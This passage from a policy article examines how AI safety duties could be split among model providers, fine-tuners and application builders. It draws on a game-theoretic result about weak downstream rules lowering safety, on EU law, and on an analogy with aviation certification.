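Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally. With no rule, the generalist does best by bringing safety to 0.25 and the specialist by adding another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

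Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the product already reaches. The generalist can then invest nothing, because the law will make the specialist reach 0.4 alone. This saves the generalist 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.05 in revenue, so it stops investing and final safety falls to 0.4. The specialist spends 0.16 to earn 0.2, which is just enough to keep it in the market.

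The table compares this rule with others under the same equal split. The first and last rows are Laufer and colleagues' figures, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Minimum level required | Level the generalist reaches | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
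| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these figures, a minimum for the specialist has no effect below 0.375, lowers safety between 0.375 and 0.5, and raises it above 0.5. A strict rule for the specialist alone can make the product as safe as rules for both would, but the generalist then takes all the profit.

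Both companies are better off when both are regulated than when neither is. They wouldn't reach that result on their own, because once the generalist has paid for its extra safety work, the specialist earns more by adding only its usual 0.25. The law makes each company's promise believable to the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

They prove that with costs of this form, there is always some weak minimum for the specialist that lowers safety, provided both companies get a share of the revenue. They also found this effect in simulations of nearly 50,000 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety.

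The result depends heavily on the assumption that the specialist can replace whatever safety work the generalist leaves out. The clinic's software company could add a filter if the laboratory weakened its own, but it couldn't teach the base model Portuguese. If the laboratory neglected Portuguese, the product would get worse, and both companies might lose more revenue than the laboratory saved. The game also assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is and pay accordingly, that everyone obeys the rule, and that nobody gets sued. A laboratory with thousands of customers probably wouldn't cut its safety work because of a rule for one industry, although in one of the paper's examples, a safety minimum for all three specialists lowers safety in two of the three markets.

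The assumption of a fixed revenue split also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' own example of backfiring, the minimum safety level is 0.49 and the companies renegotiate the split. Safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the generalist's share of revenue rises from half to about 88%, leaving the specialist with no profit.

The game gives lawmakers a reason to be suspicious of weak rules for downstream firms, such as a short checklist, when the laboratory has no duties. A large laboratory could point to its customers' compliance and do less itself. The game doesn't predict that a particular law will backfire.

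*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* uses a similar game-theoretic model to study consumers' gains rather than safety. According to the paper, a policy that forces down the prices of finished AI products can lower their quality by giving downstream firms less reason to pay for fine-tuning. A safety duty that took most of a small firm's profit margin might have a similar effect.

### Shared duties and a compulsory flow of information

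Under a shared scheme, each company would be responsible for its own part and give the others the information they need. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, propose keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible in regulated fields, but giving its suppliers duties based on what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

The EU's AI Act already works partly this way. Paul and Nandy explain that a downstream firm can normally rely on the laboratory's published summary of its training data and has to document only what it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data and document library. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) recommends that laboratories also state clearly whether and under what conditions their model is suitable for high-risk systems. Standard contract terms could help small firms get this information,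 and public-sector buyers have already drafted a set with the European Commission's support.

Under EU food law's "one step back, one step forward" rule, a food business must be able to identify who supplied each product and which businesses it sold the product to. If AI companies had to do the same, the clinic would need to identify only the software company as its supplier, the software company only the data firm, and the data firm only the laboratory. After an incident, a regulator could follow the records back to the model and forward to every other product built on it. The FDA's proposed master files could do part of this for medical devices, but only if laboratories chose to file them.

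When people modify published models and share the results, the documents describing the original tend to go missing or become outdated. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard template for documenting such models, but the firms that copy them most carelessly are unlikely to fill it in. Sharing sites such as Hugging Face could refuse uploads that don't name the original model, though an uploader could still lie.

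Shared duties can also leave nobody clearly responsible, because each company can blame another. The best way to avoid this is to make one company answerable for the finished product and give the others a few specific duties that a regulator can check. The software company would have to show that the triage assistant works. The laboratory would have to disclose known weaknesses and give, say, 60 days' notice of a new version, and the data firm would have to report how its training changed the model.

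### Aircraft, engines and modifications

Aviation divides responsibility in this way. In the United States and the EU, no aircraft or major component can enter commercial service without a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules. Engines are certified separately from the aircraft that carry them. The engine maker must supply operating limits and installation instructions, and the aircraft maker must show that the engine works safely once installed.

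A company other than the manufacturer needs a supplemental type certificate to change a certified aircraft. Williams and colleagues give the example of a firm that fits winglets, the upturned wing tips that save fuel. The firm has to test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, not just whether they are well made. Minor changes, which don't appreciably affect weight, balance, strength or reliability, go through a lighter process. A fundamental redesign of the flight-control software may need a new type certificate.

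In the clinic's case, the laboratory would be the engine maker and the software company the aircraft maker. The data firm, which altered the model, would need a supplemental certificate. To get it, the firm would have to check how fine-tuning on 50,000 English nurse calls had affected the model's other abilities, including its understanding of other languages. The software company would then test the model inside the assistant. Either test might have caught the mistake about the woman's chest pain.

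The comparison is imperfect in several ways. An engine does one job, so its maker can state its thrust and maximum temperature, and an aircraft maker can design around those figures, but a laboratory can't list every question its model will receive or guarantee the answers. It could publish a safety case that states its limits, for example that the laboratory tested the model with web access but not with control of other software, and did not test it on emergency medicine. Anyone who went outside those limits would have to do their own tests. Such limits are less precise than a maximum temperature, and two firms could interpret them differently in good faith.

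The division into minor and major changes is also harder to apply to AI models. An aircraft engineer can usually predict which properties a new part will affect, but a fine-tuner often has to test the model to find out. Even minor changes would therefore need a quick test before they could be classified.

Cursor releases improved versions of its model several times a day, so no authority could certify each one as regulators certify aircraft, which often serve for decades. An authority could instead approve the tests in advance, as the FDA does in its change control plans, and require a new review only when a version fails them. Aviation regulators also bar uncertified aircraft from carrying passengers, whereas most AI products can go on sale without approval. Full certification would therefore make sense only where a regulator already controls entry to the market, as with medical devices,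 or for a very small number of powerful models. Elsewhere, a law could borrow the principle that whoever changes a part must test how the change affects the whole.

### What each party could cover

The clinic's case and the scaffold experiments suggest what each company can contribute. Reed and colleagues note that the firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although they prepare it for the settings where harm occurs. The costs in the table are therefore typical rather than fixed, since Cursor, for example, could afford far more than the data firm.

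| Party | What it can know | What it can change | What it can usually pay for | Harm missed if the law covers only this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its training data, general weaknesses and, if it hosts the model, patterns of misuse across customers | Base weights, hosted access and the timing of updates | Large-scale tests for severe dangers, and specialist staff | A triage assistant misses heart attacks because of its instructions, or someone strips the safeguards from published weights |
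| Fine-tuner | Its own data and, if it tests before and after, how the model's behaviour changed | The fine-tuned weights | A standard set of tests, and rarely a full safety case | A base model that nobody fine-tuned helps with a weapon, or a scaffold makes it much better at hacking |
| Scaffold builder | The product's purpose, its users and its logs | Prompts, tools, filters and the choice of model | Tests of its own product, but not of everything the base model can do | A hidden flaw in the base model affects hundreds of other products, or a criminal uses the model without any scaffold |
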